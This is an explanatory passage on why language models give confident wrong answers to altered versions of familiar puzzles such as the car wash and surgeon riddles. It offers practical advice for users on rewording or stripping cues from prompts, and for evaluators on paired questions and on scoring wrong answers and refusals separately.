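Rewards for abstaining can discourage guesses, but they do little about confident wrong answers. "I don't know" is a poor reply to an altered problem, since the prompt usually contains everything the model needs. Long reasoning can also hide the need to abstain. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), when models reasoned at length about problems beyond their ability, 57% to 68% of the failures were coherent-looking derivations with subtle errors. A reward for stopping would have to teach the model to recognise such a derivation as a failure.

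### What users can do

Rewording a question is a quick way to catch some wrong answers. If a model gives two dates for the same event, at least one is wrong, and the user should look up the date. But a model may give the same wrong answer to every wording, especially when all the wordings resemble the same famous problem.

Removing the cue is more informative. For the car wash, that means leaving out the distance and asking only whether to walk or drive there to have the car washed. For the surgeon riddle, it means leaving out the refusal to operate and the "how is this possible?", and asking how a male surgeon is related to a boy if the surgeon is the boy's father. If the answer changes, the cue was probably affecting the original answer.

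A user can also start a new conversation and ask only about the fact that decides the answer, such as whether a car has to be at a car wash to be washed there. If the model gets this right, the user can add the fact to the original question. If a detail is deliberately unusual, the prompt should say so. Asking the model to state the goal and its requirements before its recommendation is also worth trying on practical questions, though the evidence comes mainly from one puzzle.

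### What evaluators can do

An evaluator should test a remedy on pairs of questions in which one small edit changes the right answer, and also on paraphrases that leave the answer the same. Each question in a pair needs its own grading instructions, so that the grader doesn't enforce a constraint that the edit removed.

A test of a remedy should use new questions, including some that differ from earlier ones in form as well as in names and numbers. It should count wrong answers and refusals separately, or a method that turns "I don't know" into guesses will look like an improvement. It should also use the product's full prompt, since instructions that work alone can fail inside a longer prompt.
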